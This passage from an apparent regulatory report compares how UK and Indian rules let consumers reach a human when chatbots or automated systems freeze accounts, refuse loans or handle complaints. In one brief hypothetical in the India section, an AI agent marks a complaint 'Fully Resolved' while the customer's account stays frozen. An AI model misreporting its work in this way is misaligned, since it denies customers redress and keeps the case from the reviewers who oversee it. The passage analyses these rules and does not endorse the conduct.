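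The FCA does not tell firms which support channels to offer. It accepts in its guidance that a firm could design a product with digital-only support for a "tech-savvy" market, and would not expect that firm to add a full telephone or branch service for everyone else. The firm must make the limits clear before customers sign up, and the support it offers must work.

Such a firm also needs a way to handle unusual problems, including fraud and security concerns, technical faults and sensitive cases. For some of these, the FCA considers it "likely" that the firm will have to provide a "real-time human interface", such as a phone line. This is the closest the Duty comes to requiring access to a person.

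It isn't a binding rule, and "likely" leaves room for a firm to show that its AI deals with these problems just as well. The FCA published the guidance in July 2022, before the current generation of chatbots, but the draft replacement in its *Consumer Duty* (2026), a consultation paper published in June, repeats the sentence word for word. That makes it harder for a firm to argue that the sentence is out of date. The FCA expects to publish its final decisions in the first quarter of 2027.

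Two examples in the guidance show how the FCA applies the standard. In one, which the FCA calls poor practice, an automated phone system offers options for a few common problems but none for customers with any other problem. A staffed line would fix this, but a better automated system might too.

The other example closely resembles the case of the man with the frozen account. A payments firm lets customers with frozen accounts contact it only through online chat. Many questions go unanswered, and one adviser after another joins the chat and asks for the same information. The FCA again finds that the support does not work. These customers had reached people, but they did not get an answer or any sign that someone was dealing with the problem. So a bank could not satisfy the Duty just by adding a person to the man's chat.

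The Duty also doesn't set a maximum time for reaching an adviser. The FCA accepts that what counts as a reasonable delay depends on the situation, so a wait that is acceptable for changing a regular payment may be too long for blocking a stolen card. A man who needs his wages by Monday has a strong argument that several days is too long, but he can't point to a deadline the bank has missed.

### Customers in vulnerable circumstances

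A customer's need for a human is clearest when the firm's usual channel does not work for them. The FCA expects firms to respond flexibly to customers with "characteristics of vulnerability", such as poor health or a recent bereavement, and says firms will usually need to offer these customers another channel or adapt the existing one. This does not entitle every customer to their preferred channel. Some people find phone calls difficult, and one of the FCA's examples of good practice is a bank that helped a customer with mental health problems through web chat with an adviser.

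Customers can also become vulnerable after they sign up. For instance, a confident app user who gets into financial difficulty might lose internet access, and the FCA expects a digital-only firm to have a process for preventing harm when this happens. The firm does not have to build a full telephone service, but it would need some way for that customer to get help, even if only with leaving the service.

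Disabled customers have a separate right under the Equality Act 2010, which requires firms to make reasonable adjustments. If a customer cannot follow a chatbot's questions because of a learning disability, the reasonable adjustment may well be to let them speak to a person. Because this duty is in a statute, customers can sue a firm that breaches it, whereas they cannot sue for a breach of the Consumer Duty itself.

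In all these cases, the firm must first find out that the customer needs something different. The FCA does not expect the firm to identify every vulnerable customer. But if the customer's only contact is with an AI system, that system has to detect signs of the need or make it easy for the customer to disclose it.

### What reviews of automated support have found

Chatbots did this poorly in a test described in the Lending Standards Board's *Customer Outcomes in Digital Communication Journeys* (2025). The board, which oversaw voluntary standards for UK lenders, sent mystery shoppers on 190 visits to the webchat services of ten banks and lenders. Credit Connect's *Financial services providers' webchats are inconsistent in meeting customer needs* (2025) reports how the shoppers rated chatbots and human advisers.

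| Shopper's view | Chatbot | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| My circumstances were understood | 35% | 74% |
| Signs of vulnerability were addressed | 31% | 50% |
| Signs of financial difficulty were picked up | 57% | 73% |

Among chatbot users, 59% found the exchange unhelpful or very unhelpful, while 77% of those who chatted with a person found it helpful or very helpful.

These figures measure shoppers' impressions, not whether anyone's problem was solved, and they cover only ten firms. Rigid scripts may also have caused much of the trouble. About 74% of poor experiences involved fully templated chats, while 89% of excellent ones allowed a free-flowing conversation, which newer AI can offer. Human advisers also fell short, as half their customers did not feel that signs of vulnerability had been addressed. The Lending Standards Board's *Mind the Gap* (2025) records that the board ended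 its work later in 2025, so it will not repeat the test with newer systems.

More recent mystery shopping by the charity Money and Mental Health was more encouraging. *What connects broccoli, AI and good practice* (Stevens, 2026) reports that some banks spotted signs of vulnerability and sent customers to the right team more quickly.

The FCA's review, *Consumer support outcome* (2025), drew on a 2024 survey that 356 firms answered and a closer look at 40 firms. The FCA praised firms whose chatbots automatically passed questions about bereavement to staff, and a firm that programmed its web chat to flag words suggesting vulnerability and move those customers into a priority queue. About 48% of the firms surveyed said they had dedicated phone support for vulnerable customers.

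The review also found hard-to-access information and long waits, including longer waits for existing customers who wanted to cancel or downgrade a product. In a separate FCA consumer survey, people had trouble finding the right contact details, or could not find them, in 19% of recent contacts with financial firms. The FCA published the review's findings as examples for other firms to learn from. It did not name the weaker firms or announce penalties.

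### Does a complaint have to reach a person?

The FCA's complaint rules, in the DISP part of its Handbook, apply alongside the Duty and set stricter standards, but they let firms automate most of the process.

| Stage | What must happen | Does it require a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Making the complaint | The customer can use any reasonable means | No |
| Investigation | The firm investigates competently, diligently and impartially | No |
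| Oversight | A senior individual at the firm is responsible for complaints handling | Yes, but the customer may never meet them |
| Reply | The firm sends a final response, or explains the delay, within eight weeks | No |
| Outside adjudication | The Financial Ombudsman Service decides the dispute | Yes |

A complaint doesn't need a special form, so the bank probably received a valid one when the man typed that he wanted to complain about losing access to his wages, even though the chatbot only thanked him for his patience. The bank's time limit for responding would run from then. For many complaints about payments, the limit is 15 business days rather than eight weeks, but either is far too long for someone whose rent is due on Monday.

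An AI agent might competently investigate a simple complaint, such as one about a duplicated fee. Impartiality is harder to show when a system reviews its own decision. If the same AI system froze the man's account and then used the same data to reject his complaint about the freeze, the bank would struggle to call the investigation impartial. A separate system that assessed his evidence afresh might meet the standard, though it would be safer to give the case to an employee who could lift the freeze.

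Customers normally have six months from the firm's final response to take a dispute to the ombudsman. They can also go to the ombudsman if the firm misses its deadline to respond, so a bank cannot use a chatbot to hold up a complaint indefinitely. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 provides for an "independent person" to resolve these disputes, based on what the ombudsman considers fair and reasonable. An ombudsman's final decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it.

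The woman could argue that her bank treated her unfairly by ignoring proof that she had paid her debt, but an ombudsman would be more likely to award her compensation than a loan.

### What the Financial Ombudsman Service asked for

On 2 April, the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) published a submission to the Mills Review setting out its concerns about AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow. Few complaints concerned firms' use of AI, but the service was seeing much more AI use on the consumer's side.

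When someone brings a dispute, a caseworker usually makes an initial assessment, and either side can respond. The service estimated from a small early sample that AI had contributed to up to 35% of these responses. The estimate covers only this stage, not the complaints themselves.

Some of the AI-assisted responses were clearer and better argued. AI can help people who have difficulty writing or are not fluent in English. Other responses were long and incoherent, or cited laws and past decisions that did not exist. Professional representatives sometimes sent about 200 pages in reply to a provisional decision of six to eight pages. Caseworkers have to check all this material, and some heavy users of AI became less willing to accept an initial assessment. This could lengthen waits for the one stage at which a consumer is sure of reaching a person.

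The service uses AI to help its own staff but says people still make its decisions. It was more worried about firms using AI to sort incoming complaints. Automated sorting can speed up replies, but a rigid system might filter out the unusual cases that most need attention. The service wanted firms to prove that their systems identify and support vulnerable customers.

It asked the FCA for clarity on routes to a human and for guidance "reinforcing" that consumers can request human review and a plain English explanation where AI influenced an outcome. "Reinforcing" suggests that consumers already have this right, but the Duty contains no general right to human review, and data protection law covers only some automated decisions. A right that applied whenever AI influenced an outcome would go further than either.

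The government wants to change the ombudsman's role. Its *Review of the Financial Ombudsman Service* concluded that the service needed reform to stop it acting as a "quasi-regulator" and to align it better with the FCA. If ombudsmen have to follow the FCA's rules more closely, they may have less freedom to decide that a firm should have offered a human when no rule required one.

### What the Mills Review concluded

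Mills's view was similar to the FCA's guidance on customer support, but more cautious. He wrote that AI could make support more widely available, but firms "may still need" people for complex or sensitive issues. He found the Duty straightforward to apply when AI supports human decisions, but harder when a system acts for customers continuously. A customer who agreed to that once may not understand what the system is doing months later, and may lose money before noticing anything to complain about.

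The Senior Managers Regime makes named executives personally accountable for parts of a firm's business. Mills thinks this still works, but warns that a firm may struggle to show meaningful human control over its most autonomous systems. The regime lets the FCA hold an executive responsible, but it does not give customers a way to reach a person.

Mills writes that consumers will need to be able to understand and challenge AI-driven decisions, especially when something goes wrong, but he largely leaves it to others to work out how. He recommends that the FCA clarify how the Duty applies to more autonomous systems, and that it expect firms to keep testing those systems after launch and detect when they exceed their limits. He also recommends that the FCA work with the ombudsman and other regulators on how AI affects complaints and redress. None of his seven priority recommendations would give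 consumers a right to reach a human.

People who take financial advice from general-purpose AI tools such as ChatGPT have even less protection, according to Mills. For the review, Yonder Consulting surveyed more than 5,000 people with UK bank accounts, according to the FCA. Mills reports that around 26% of consumers trust these tools for financial advice, and that few realise they may have no formal route to redress if the advice is wrong. The ombudsman confirmed that advice from unregulated AI platforms is outside its remit. Mills recommended that the FCA review, within three to six months, whether to extend its rules.

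According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the Duty will remain unchanged, though the law firm expects the FCA to clarify how the Duty applies to autonomous AI. Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes outcome of Mills Review on AI-driven change* (2026) advised firms in July to watch for the examples of good and poor practice the FCA had promised for later that year.

### Should the FCA create an explicit right?

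The FCA prefers to set the result that firms must achieve and let them decide how. In its June consultation, it wrote that the Duty had allowed it to remove prescriptive standards, resist new ones, and act against harm without first writing a rule. As evidence that this works, it estimated that the Duty had earned savers an extra £4 billion a year in interest. However, a regulator can compare interest rates much more easily than it can see how many people gave up on a chatbot when they needed a person.

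Flexibility does have an advantage for customers. If the FCA required every firm to offer a human, a bank could comply by hiring call-centre workers with no power to solve anything. Under the Duty, the regulator can object that the support failed, whether a human or an AI provided it. A broad rule would also impose costs on simple savings apps whose customers rarely need to talk to anyone. Mills found that firms and other respondents to his review wanted clearer guidance rather than a new system, although firms have an obvious interest in avoiding new obligations.

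The case for an explicit right is that, under the Duty, the firm first decides whether its AI meets a customer's needs. When the firm gets this wrong, the people affected are often those whose needs its systems failed to identify. They then have to argue about what a prudent firm would have done, whereas with an explicit right they would only have to ask for a person.

A narrow right to reach a human would avoid most of the FCA's objections. It could require a firm that blocks someone's access to their money to connect them quickly to an employee with authority to review the block. The EU's planned payments law includes a limited version of this right, but doesn't require the employee to have that authority, which is what matters most for the man with the frozen account. A UK rule could require it without making staff answer every routine question. The main cost would be staffing at times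 such as Friday night.

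## What right to human review did the UK keep in its data law?

In the UK, people can still ask for a human to review a significant decision that a firm made about them without meaningful human involvement. But the law no longer bans most of these decisions. A bank can refuse loans automatically as long as it tells applicants about the decision, lets them respond and has a person reconsider it if they ask. Tighter limits apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health.

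The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The old text, reproduced in Fieldfisher's *Article 22*, allowed solely automated decisions in the same three cases as the EU's: contract, legal authorisation and explicit consent. On 5 February 2026, section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that text with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards", and notes that the new articles are not retroactive. Someone whose bank refused them in January 2026 would have to rely on the old Article 22.

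### Which decisions count?

Under Article 22A, a decision is significant if it has a legal effect on the person or a "similarly significant effect". It is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling.

The Act does not define "meaningful" any further, which leaves much to the data protection regulator. On 31 March 2026 the regulator, then the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), and took comments until 29 May. The Information Commission, a new body with the same powers, replaced the ICO on 30 September, according to the government's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The guidance was apparently still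 a draft on 13 November, when the Commission's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

In the ICO's draft on automated decision-making (ADM), the chapter *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) distinguishes decisions from the simple application of a rule. If a shop decides which payment cards it accepts and its system rejects the others, a human made the decision. A lender's argument that its cut-off score is the same kind of rule would look weak, because the system has to evaluate the applicant's data to produce a score, and the ICO lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as a significant decision.

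The draft would also help the man with the frozen account. It gives an automated freeze over suspected fraud as an example of a decision that can be significant, because of its effect on the customer's finances. In the EU, he would have to rely on a line in the GDPR's preamble to argue that the freeze was significant.

The rules might also cover people who get a loan on poor terms. The ICO lists "dynamic pricing" among the things that can significantly affect someone's choices, and the law firm Slaughter and May thinks examples like this could bring more decisions and industries within the rules. The draft recommends that firms apply the safeguards to all customers if they cannot reliably tell which ones an automated decision will affect significantly.

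### When has a human really taken part?

For human involvement to be meaningful, the ICO expects a person to review each decision before it takes effect, understand the system's logic and limits, consider the relevant data and have the authority to change the result. A lender whose staff check one refusal in fifty has made the other forty-nine without meaningful human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the applicant's details does not count.

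In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's system analyses customers' spending and repayment history and decides whether to offer them a higher credit card limit. An employee reviews a case only if the customer challenges the result. The ICO treats the decision as solely automated, so a bank cannot use its appeals process as proof that humans make its decisions.

Firms may wrongly conclude that their decisions involve meaningful human review. Inside Privacy describes an ICO report on recruitment in which many employers said their tools only supported human decisions, but the regulator's evidence suggested that there was often no meaningful human involvement. The ICO (2026) also mentions inconsistent practice in its draft impact assessment for the guidance. Neither finding is specific to lenders, but an underwriter who always follows the score would raise the same problem.

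### What can a lender now automate?

A UK lender still needs one of the general lawful grounds for using personal data, but that ground can now be its "legitimate interests" if these outweigh the effect on the applicant. It no longer has to show that automating the decision was necessary for the loan contract, a point EU lenders and regulators argue about.

Article 22B keeps a stricter rule for what data law calls special categories, including health, religion and trade union membership. The rule applies even if the decision is based only partly on such data. Suppose a lender's model reads an applicant's bank transactions and infers from payments to a clinic that she is ill. The lender could use that inference in a solely automated refusal only if one of two conditions applied:

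- she had given explicit consent to the use of all the personal data behind the decision;
- the decision was necessary for a contract, or a law required or authorised it, and there was also a substantial public interest in using the sensitive data.

Few personal loans would meet the public interest test, so the lender would probably need consent. The consent condition looks stricter than before, because under the old article a lender could get consent for the sensitive data and rely on the contract for the rest.

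Article 22B also bars firms from basing these decisions on a "recognised legitimate interest". This is a separate ground for purposes that Parliament has approved in advance, including crime prevention, and firms using it do not have to weigh the effect on the individual. It would otherwise be the obvious choice for a fraud-monitoring system. If the man's bank wants the system to freeze accounts without human involvement, it must use another ground, such as ordinary legitimate interests, which requires the bank to weigh that effect.

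### What happens after an automated refusal?

Under Article 22C, the firm must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations (put their side), obtain human intervention and contest the result. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) explains how these safeguards should work.

The woman whose bank refused her a loan within seconds knows only that she did not meet its lending criteria. That would not be enough under the draft, which requires the bank to explain her particular decision rather than describe the system in general. The ICO says a loan applicant might need to know what data the system used, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. The bank should also say whether another organisation's data influenced the result. If it told her that an unpaid debt on her credit file had counted against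 her, she would know what proof to send.

When the bank tells a customer its decision, it should also explain how to challenge it. The customer can then send evidence and ask for a person to review the decision in the same message, since the ICO expects people to use these rights together. Article 22C does not entitle the customer to a phone call or a meeting.

The regulator uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for good practice, a distinction that Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, mentions in passing. It matters a good deal here. The draft says the bank *must* provide a review that could change the decision. Most of the detail about the reviewer is a "should". The reviewer should:

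- have the discretion and authority to change the outcome;
- have suitable training and understand the system's outputs, limits and risks;
- see all the relevant data and original facts that the system used;
- consider any new evidence from the customer.

A lender could try to depart from this list, but a review would be hard to call genuine if the reviewer could not see the file or overturn the refusal.

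The bank should record how the human reviewer examined the case. It should also track the results of all its reviews, because frequent reversals could mean something is wrong with the system. The customer has to be able to start a review, so random quality checks are no substitute.

The time limits are the same as in the EU, so the bank normally has up to a month to respond. If the reviewer looks at her proof and still refuses her, she probably cannot use Article 22C again, because a person has now made the decision.

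The man can use the same rights to challenge the freeze. The Act lets police withhold the safeguards when necessary to protect an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. Article 22C gives banks no equivalent exception, though other laws, such as the ban on tipping off suspected money launderers, may limit what his bank can tell him.

### How does this differ from the EU?

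| Question | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Can a lender fully automate a refusal? | Only under the contract, law or consent exception | Yes, with tighter limits for sensitive data |
| Can the applicant then get a human review? | Yes | Yes |
| Is a credit agency's score itself a decision? | Yes, if the lender draws strongly on it | Unsettled |
| Can the applicant get a review if an officer weighed the score with other evidence? | Yes, under the Consumer Credit Directive | Not under Articles 22A to 22D |

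The woman would get much the same review in the UK and the EU if no employee had considered her application, but the rules differ on what the bank must justify beforehand. An EU regulator can tell a lender to stop automating its refusals if no exception applies, even if the lender's reviews are excellent. A UK lender can keep automating them if it has a lawful ground and good safeguards.

UK law on credit scores is unsettled because the EU court decided SCHUFA after Brexit. UK courts can take the ruling into account but do not have to follow it. The ICO's draft might lead to a similar result, since it defines a decision as a conclusion that may "impact or influence actions taken". A score that leads a bank to refuse someone could count as a decision under that definition. The law firm Wiggin calls the definition expansive, and the ICO could still narrow it.

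An applicant refused by a careless loan officer is worse off in the UK, where the EU's new credit rules do not apply.

Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* calls the new articles, together with looser rules on reusing data for AI, the most significant divergence from the EU's GDPR since Brexit. That may be true of data law as a whole, but the change is smaller for lending because UK banks were already automating refusals under the contract exception.

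### Why did the government change the law?

Ministers argued that the old rules were hard to apply and discouraged organisations from using automation that could improve services and help the economy grow. They thought people would still have enough protection if firms had to explain their decisions and offer a human review. Lenders gain some certainty because they no longer risk a regulator deciding that a human could have assessed the application instead.

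Privacy International's *PI’s response to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology* objects that the Act shifts the burden from the organisations that use personal data to the people the data is about. Firms used to need a specific justification before automating a decision, but now more depends on customers understanding what happened and asking for a person to review it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by members of both Houses of Parliament, found that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them, though it does not make Privacy International's argument about the Act.

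The objection is fair, although under the old law refused applicants also had to ask for human review themselves whenever an exception applied. Article 22C at least requires the firm to tell them about the decision. Borrowers could be better placed to use the right than before if the final guidance keeps the draft's requirement for specific explanations, but Privacy International's criticism will look much stronger if lenders are allowed to give vague ones.

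Critics of the bill also objected to the powers it gave ministers. Under Article 22D, the government can, with the approval of both Houses, make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement or a similarly significant effect. Regulations that treated a brief check by an employee as meaningful would take many refusals outside Article 22C. Ministers can also use the powers to help consumers, for example by adding safeguards or setting a two-day deadline for frozen accounts. Ministers do not appear to have used the powers yet.

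### AI agents and enforcement

The Information Commission, formerly the ICO, opened a call for evidence on AI agents on 8 October 2026. The 37-page document explains how the regulator interprets the law, including on automated decisions, and asks firms how they manage in practice. Rijo reports that it creates no binding duties, but the answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the regulator will consider when it enforces the law. Articles 22A to 22D already apply to an agent that makes a significant decision about a customer. A customer stuck with a chatbot that is unhelpful but makes no such decision would have to rely on the Consumer Duty instead.

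Breaking Article 22B or 22C can lead to a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The EU's maximum is similar. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine for Uber to automated decisions under Article 22.

A customer whose bank ignores a request for review can complain to the Information Commission, but may not get much help. In June, Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reported that critics were threatening the regulator with legal action for "ignoring" thousands of complaints. The critics compared its new system for sorting complaints to a "digital bin". The customer can also sue the bank for compensation or ask a court to make it comply, though the legal costs could easily exceed the value of a small loan.

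## How does India bring a rejected complaint before a person?

In India, when a large bank or lender plans to reject a complaint, the complaint goes automatically to an internal ombudsman, a senior reviewer who has never worked for the firm. If the firm still rejects it, or misses its deadline to reply, the customer can go to the RBI Ombudsman, an official of the central bank. Both reviewers must be people. But the RBI Ombudsman cannot consider a firm's commercial decisions, which probably include most loan refusals. Software can also reject an online complaint before anyone at the RBI reads it.

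### The first 30 days

On 14 January, the Reserve Bank of India (2026) issued its Internal Ombudsman Directions, with a separate version for each of six types of firm. UCO Bank's *Internal Ombudsman Scheme, 2026 for FY 2026-28* (2026) adopts the commercial-bank version as the bank's own policy. On the points that matter most to a complainant, the scheme matches the Reserve Bank of India's (2026) version for payments banks, which take deposits but do not lend.

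A complaint can be in writing or "through other modes", and it does not have to ask for a remedy, so the man with the frozen account would have made a valid complaint by typing it into his bank's chatbot. Some respondents to the draft wanted internal ombudsmen to review only complaints that sought relief. The RBI rejected this in its *Statement on the major Feedback received for Draft Master Direction* (2026), because a firm can still learn how to improve its service from a complaint with no specific request.

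The Directions require a "fully automated" system for managing complaints, and they do not stop a firm from using AI to investigate a complaint and draft the answer. But the branch, unit or other "touch point" that the complaint concerns cannot close it, even in the customer's favour. If a chatbot counts as a touch point, it could not close a complaint about its own mistakes. A complaint that the firm intends to reject or only partly resolve must also go through a review "at a fairly senior level" before it goes to the internal ombudsman.

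In ordinary cases, the firm's system must pass the complaint to the internal ombudsman within 20 days of receiving it, and the firm must send its final decision by day 30, which leaves the ombudsman at least ten days. Some complaints, such as those about unauthorised payments, have their own deadlines under RBI or card network rules. The firm must pass these on early enough to leave the ombudsman the same ten days.

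A complaint can miss the automatic review if the firm labels it wrongly. The firm must mark each complaint "Fully Resolved", "Partially Resolved" or "Wholly Rejected", and those marked "Fully Resolved" never reach the internal ombudsman. If an AI agent unblocked a customer's card but left the account frozen and marked the complaint "Fully Resolved", the internal ombudsman would not review it. The firm's auditors must check every year that escalation works. The customer could still go to the RBI Ombudsman, but would have to do that himself.

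The Directions contain no faster route for urgent cases, such as a frozen account.

### How independent is the internal ombudsman?

An internal ombudsman must have held a rank equivalent to general manager at another regulated firm or a financial regulator and have at least seven years' relevant experience. They cannot have worked for the firm or its group, and their term must end before they turn 70. The firm appoints them for three to five years and cannot cut their pay during that time. To remove them early, the firm needs approval from the board's customer service committee or, at non-bank lenders, the full board. Deputies, who need five years' experience, can decide some complaints if the firm's policy allows it.

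Internal ombudsmen work mainly from the firm's records, but they can question its staff and ask for more documents. They can also ask the customer for a written or oral statement, through their office staff, if they think it necessary, but the customer has no right to make one. Customers cannot send complaints to the internal ombudsman directly, and the firm must not publish the ombudsman's contact details. India therefore guarantees that a person reviews the complaint at this stage, but doesn't give the customer access to that person. If the chatbot never saved the proof a customer tried to upload, the reviewer may not find out that it exists.

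The internal ombudsman must record a "reasoned decision" in each case. If the ombudsman agrees with the firm, the firm's reply must tell the customer that the ombudsman reviewed the complaint. The Directions do not expressly require the firm to send the customer the ombudsman's reasons, so a customer could receive a standard refusal with one extra sentence about the review.

A firm can overrule the internal ombudsman only with a senior executive's approval. At a bank, the executive director in charge of customer service must approve. At a non-bank lender, an executive director, the managing director or the chief executive can approve, according to the version of the rules the Reserve Bank of India (2026) wrote for those firms. Every overruled case then goes to the board or its committee.

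A bank pays its internal ombudsman, who reports on administrative matters to the same director who can overrule them. But when the board committee assesses the internal ombudsman's work, it must consider how often the RBI Ombudsman later reached a substantially different decision, so an internal ombudsman who always sided with the bank would risk a poor assessment. The RBI may also examine cases in which a firm overruled its internal ombudsman and the customer then complained to the RBI Ombudsman.

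The Pioneer's *Internal Ombudsmen must deliver fair and timely grievance redressal* (2026) reports that RBI Deputy Governor Swaminathan J urged banks in a July speech to give internal ombudsmen enough authority and resources to work independently. He wanted customers to receive meaningful outcomes rather than procedural responses.

### Which firms do the two schemes cover?

Many smaller firms do not need an internal ombudsman, but the RBI Ombudsman covers most of them. The blog summary *Internal Ombudsman for Regulated Entities (Banks, NBFCs, PPI Issuers and CICs)* (2026) gives the threshold for commercial banks as ten outlets in India, the same as for payments banks. A crore in the table is 10 million, so ₹100 crore is ₹1 billion.

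| Type of firm | Does it need an internal ombudsman? | Does the RBI Ombudsman cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial, small finance or payments bank | Yes, with 10 or more outlets | Yes |
| Regional rural or co-operative bank | No | Yes, except some urban co-operative banks with deposits under ₹50 crore |
| Non-bank lender that takes deposits | Yes, with 10 or more branches | Yes |
| Other non-bank lender that deals with the public | Yes, with assets of ₹5,000 crore or more | Yes, with assets of ₹100 crore or more |
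| Non-bank issuer of prepaid cards or wallets | Yes, with more than 1 crore in circulation | Yes |
| Credit bureau | Yes | Yes |
| Housing finance company | No | No |

The gap is widest for non-bank lenders that do not take deposits. If such a lender has assets of ₹2,000 crore and rejects a complaint, no outsider reviews it unless the customer goes to the RBI Ombudsman. The RBI left rural and co-operative banks out of the internal ombudsman rules because they receive few complaints. The exemption saves small banks the cost of a senior reviewer but does not help the customers who do complain.

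### Taking the complaint to the RBI Ombudsman

The Reserve Bank of India (2026) brought its new Integrated Ombudsman Scheme into force on 1 July. The free scheme covers complaints about a "deficiency in service", which means a shortcoming in a service the firm must provide by law or otherwise. Customers must first complain to the firm and be able to prove that they did. They can go to the RBI Ombudsman if the firm's answer does not satisfy them, or if it has not replied within 30 days or any longer period that RBI or payment network rules allow. They must do so within 90 days of that deadline or the firm's last communication, whichever is later.

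The man with the frozen account should keep a screenshot of his chat as proof that he complained. He might not have to wait 30 days before going to the RBI Ombudsman. If the chatbot's message that his account was under review counts as the bank's reply, he could argue that he is already a dissatisfied customer and go at once. The bank would probably say that it had not yet answered his complaint.

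The scheme can cover a frozen account, which the complaint form lists under problems with identity checks. But the RBI Ombudsman cannot consider a complaint about action a firm took to comply with an order from a court, the police or another authority. That exclusion should not apply to this man, because the bank's own fraud-monitoring system froze his account.

Once the RBI Ombudsman's office has registered a complaint, the firm normally has 15 days to respond in writing with its documents. The firm must include the internal ombudsman's decision or, if the internal ombudsman hasn't reviewed the complaint, get their comments. The office shares the relevant material with both sides and tries to settle the dispute. It can advise the firm to take a particular step, or it can hold a conciliation meeting, in person or online, where the customer would finally talk to officials from the firm. The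 RBI decides whether to hold a meeting.

If the two sides do not settle and there are no grounds for rejecting the complaint, the RBI Ombudsman issues an award. The Ombudsman must first give both sides a chance to be heard, which can be in writing. An award can order the firm to do what it was obliged to do, such as release a customer's money, and to pay compensation. The dispute can involve any amount, but compensation is limited to ₹30 lakh (₹3 million) for losses caused by the firm's failure, plus up to ₹3 lakh for lost time, expenses, harassment and distress.

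The award lapses unless the customer accepts it within 30 days. Either side can appeal the award to the RBI executive director in charge of consumer protection, but a firm cannot appeal an award that resulted from its failure to supply information. The Reserve Bank of India (2026) confirms in its guidance that customers can appeal only against an award. If the RBI Ombudsman rejects a complaint because the service was not deficient, the customer has no appeal within the scheme.

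The RBI Ombudsman can also reject a complaint that needs "elaborate documentary and oral evidence", because the scheme provides a quick, informal procedure. A dispute about why a fraud model flagged a payment could require expert evidence and might be rejected on this ground, while a dispute about what a chatbot told a customer may need only the transcript.

The scheme requires each firm to appoint a principal nodal officer, of at least general manager rank, to represent it in these complaints. The firm must display the officer's name, phone number and email address at its branches and publish the contact details on its website. A customer stuck with a chatbot could call the officer, but the scheme does not set a deadline for the officer to answer or require them to review the freeze.

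### What changed from the 2021 scheme?

The new scheme allows more compensation than the 2021 scheme but restricts complaints and appeals more tightly. The 2021 limits were ₹20 lakh for losses and ₹1 lakh for distress and related costs, and the Reserve Bank of India pointed to the increase in a circular to banks. Customers now have 90 days from the firm's reply to bring a complaint, down from a year. They can also no longer appeal against a few kinds of rejection, such as one for lack of sufficient cause.

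Business Today's *RBI revamps customer grievance redressal* (2026) identifies the expanded role of deputy ombudsmen as a key change. Deputies can help settle complaints, close those that are settled and reject those that do not meet the filing conditions. Only a full RBI Ombudsman can issue an award or decide that the service was not deficient.

The list of covered firms has also grown, partly before the new scheme began. Indian Cooperative's *UCBs see decline in complaints* described the 2021 scheme as covering commercial banks, regional rural banks and the larger urban co-operative banks. According to Business Standard's *Banks account for 79% of RBI Ombudsman complaints; NBFC grievances rise* (2026), the RBI added state and central co-operative banks in November 2025, eight months before the 2026 scheme began. The 2021 scheme still governs complaints that the RBI received before 1 July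 2026.

### Can a refused applicant complain?

The woman whose bank refused her a loan counts as a customer, because the scheme's definition includes people who apply for a service. But clause 10(2)(a) excludes matters related to a firm's "commercial judgment or decision". The scheme does not define commercial judgment, but deciding whom to lend to is an obvious example. If her only complaint were that the bank should have given her the loan, the RBI would have to reject it without examining it.

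The clause cannot sensibly exclude every decision a firm makes, because a bank's refusal to refund a stolen payment is also a decision, and complaints like that are a large part of an ombudsman's work. Bandhan Bank's *Salient features of the Integrated Ombudsman Scheme 2026* (2026) gives customers a more natural reading, that the scheme does not cover "commercial decisions". Even that summary could mislead a refused applicant into thinking she has nothing to complain about.

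She may well have a valid complaint about how the bank handled her application. Losing her proof that she had paid the old debt, or telling her to send the wrong document, could be a deficiency in service. The complaint form's category for loans includes breaches of the Fair Practices Code, the RBI's standards for how lenders treat borrowers, so the RBI does not regard everything about lending as commercial judgment. But winning would probably not get her the loan, because the RBI Ombudsman can order a bank to meet its obligations, and the bank was never obliged to lend to her.

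The outcome is less clear when the refusal itself rests on an error. Suppose the bank's system treated the cleared debt as unpaid. The bank could argue that choosing to rely on credit files is a commercial judgment. She could reply that nobody exercised judgment in her case and that the bank processed her application badly. The scheme does not mention automated decisions, so the RBI Ombudsman could accept either argument.

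Her complaint should get a closer look from the internal ombudsman. The Directions also exclude commercial decisions, but service deficiencies in such cases "will be valid complaints". A bank cannot apply the exclusion on its own. It must send every complaint it rejects as commercial to the internal ombudsman, who must look for an "inherent deficiency in service" and consider whether the exclusion really applies.

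Someone from outside the bank's staff would therefore have to review her complaint, even if the bank called the refusal purely commercial. If they found that the bank had ignored her proof, they could recommend compensation and suggest changes to stop the problem from recurring, though the Directions give them no express power to approve a loan. If they agreed with the bank, they would send the complaint back. The bank would not have to mention the RBI Ombudsman in its reply, because that duty does not cover complaints outside the scheme. The RBI's separate proposals on AI models deal with whether a person should be accountable for the lending decision itself.

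She could also complain about the credit bureau that still lists her debt as unpaid. Both schemes cover bureaus but exclude disputes that have a remedy under Section 18 of India's credit information law, so the bureau might say that she should use that route instead. IANS's *Complaints against NBFCs jump 43.54 per cent in FY 26* (2026) reports an RBI study in which credit reporting and credit bureaus accounted for 13.7% of the grievances analysed.

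### Can software reject the complaint first?

Under clause 12(1), a complaint filed through the RBI's online portal goes through a "limited system-based validation", which uses the customer's answers to check whether the complaint meets the basic conditions for filing. If it does not, the RBI rejects it without registering it or requiring anyone to read it, and tells the customer.

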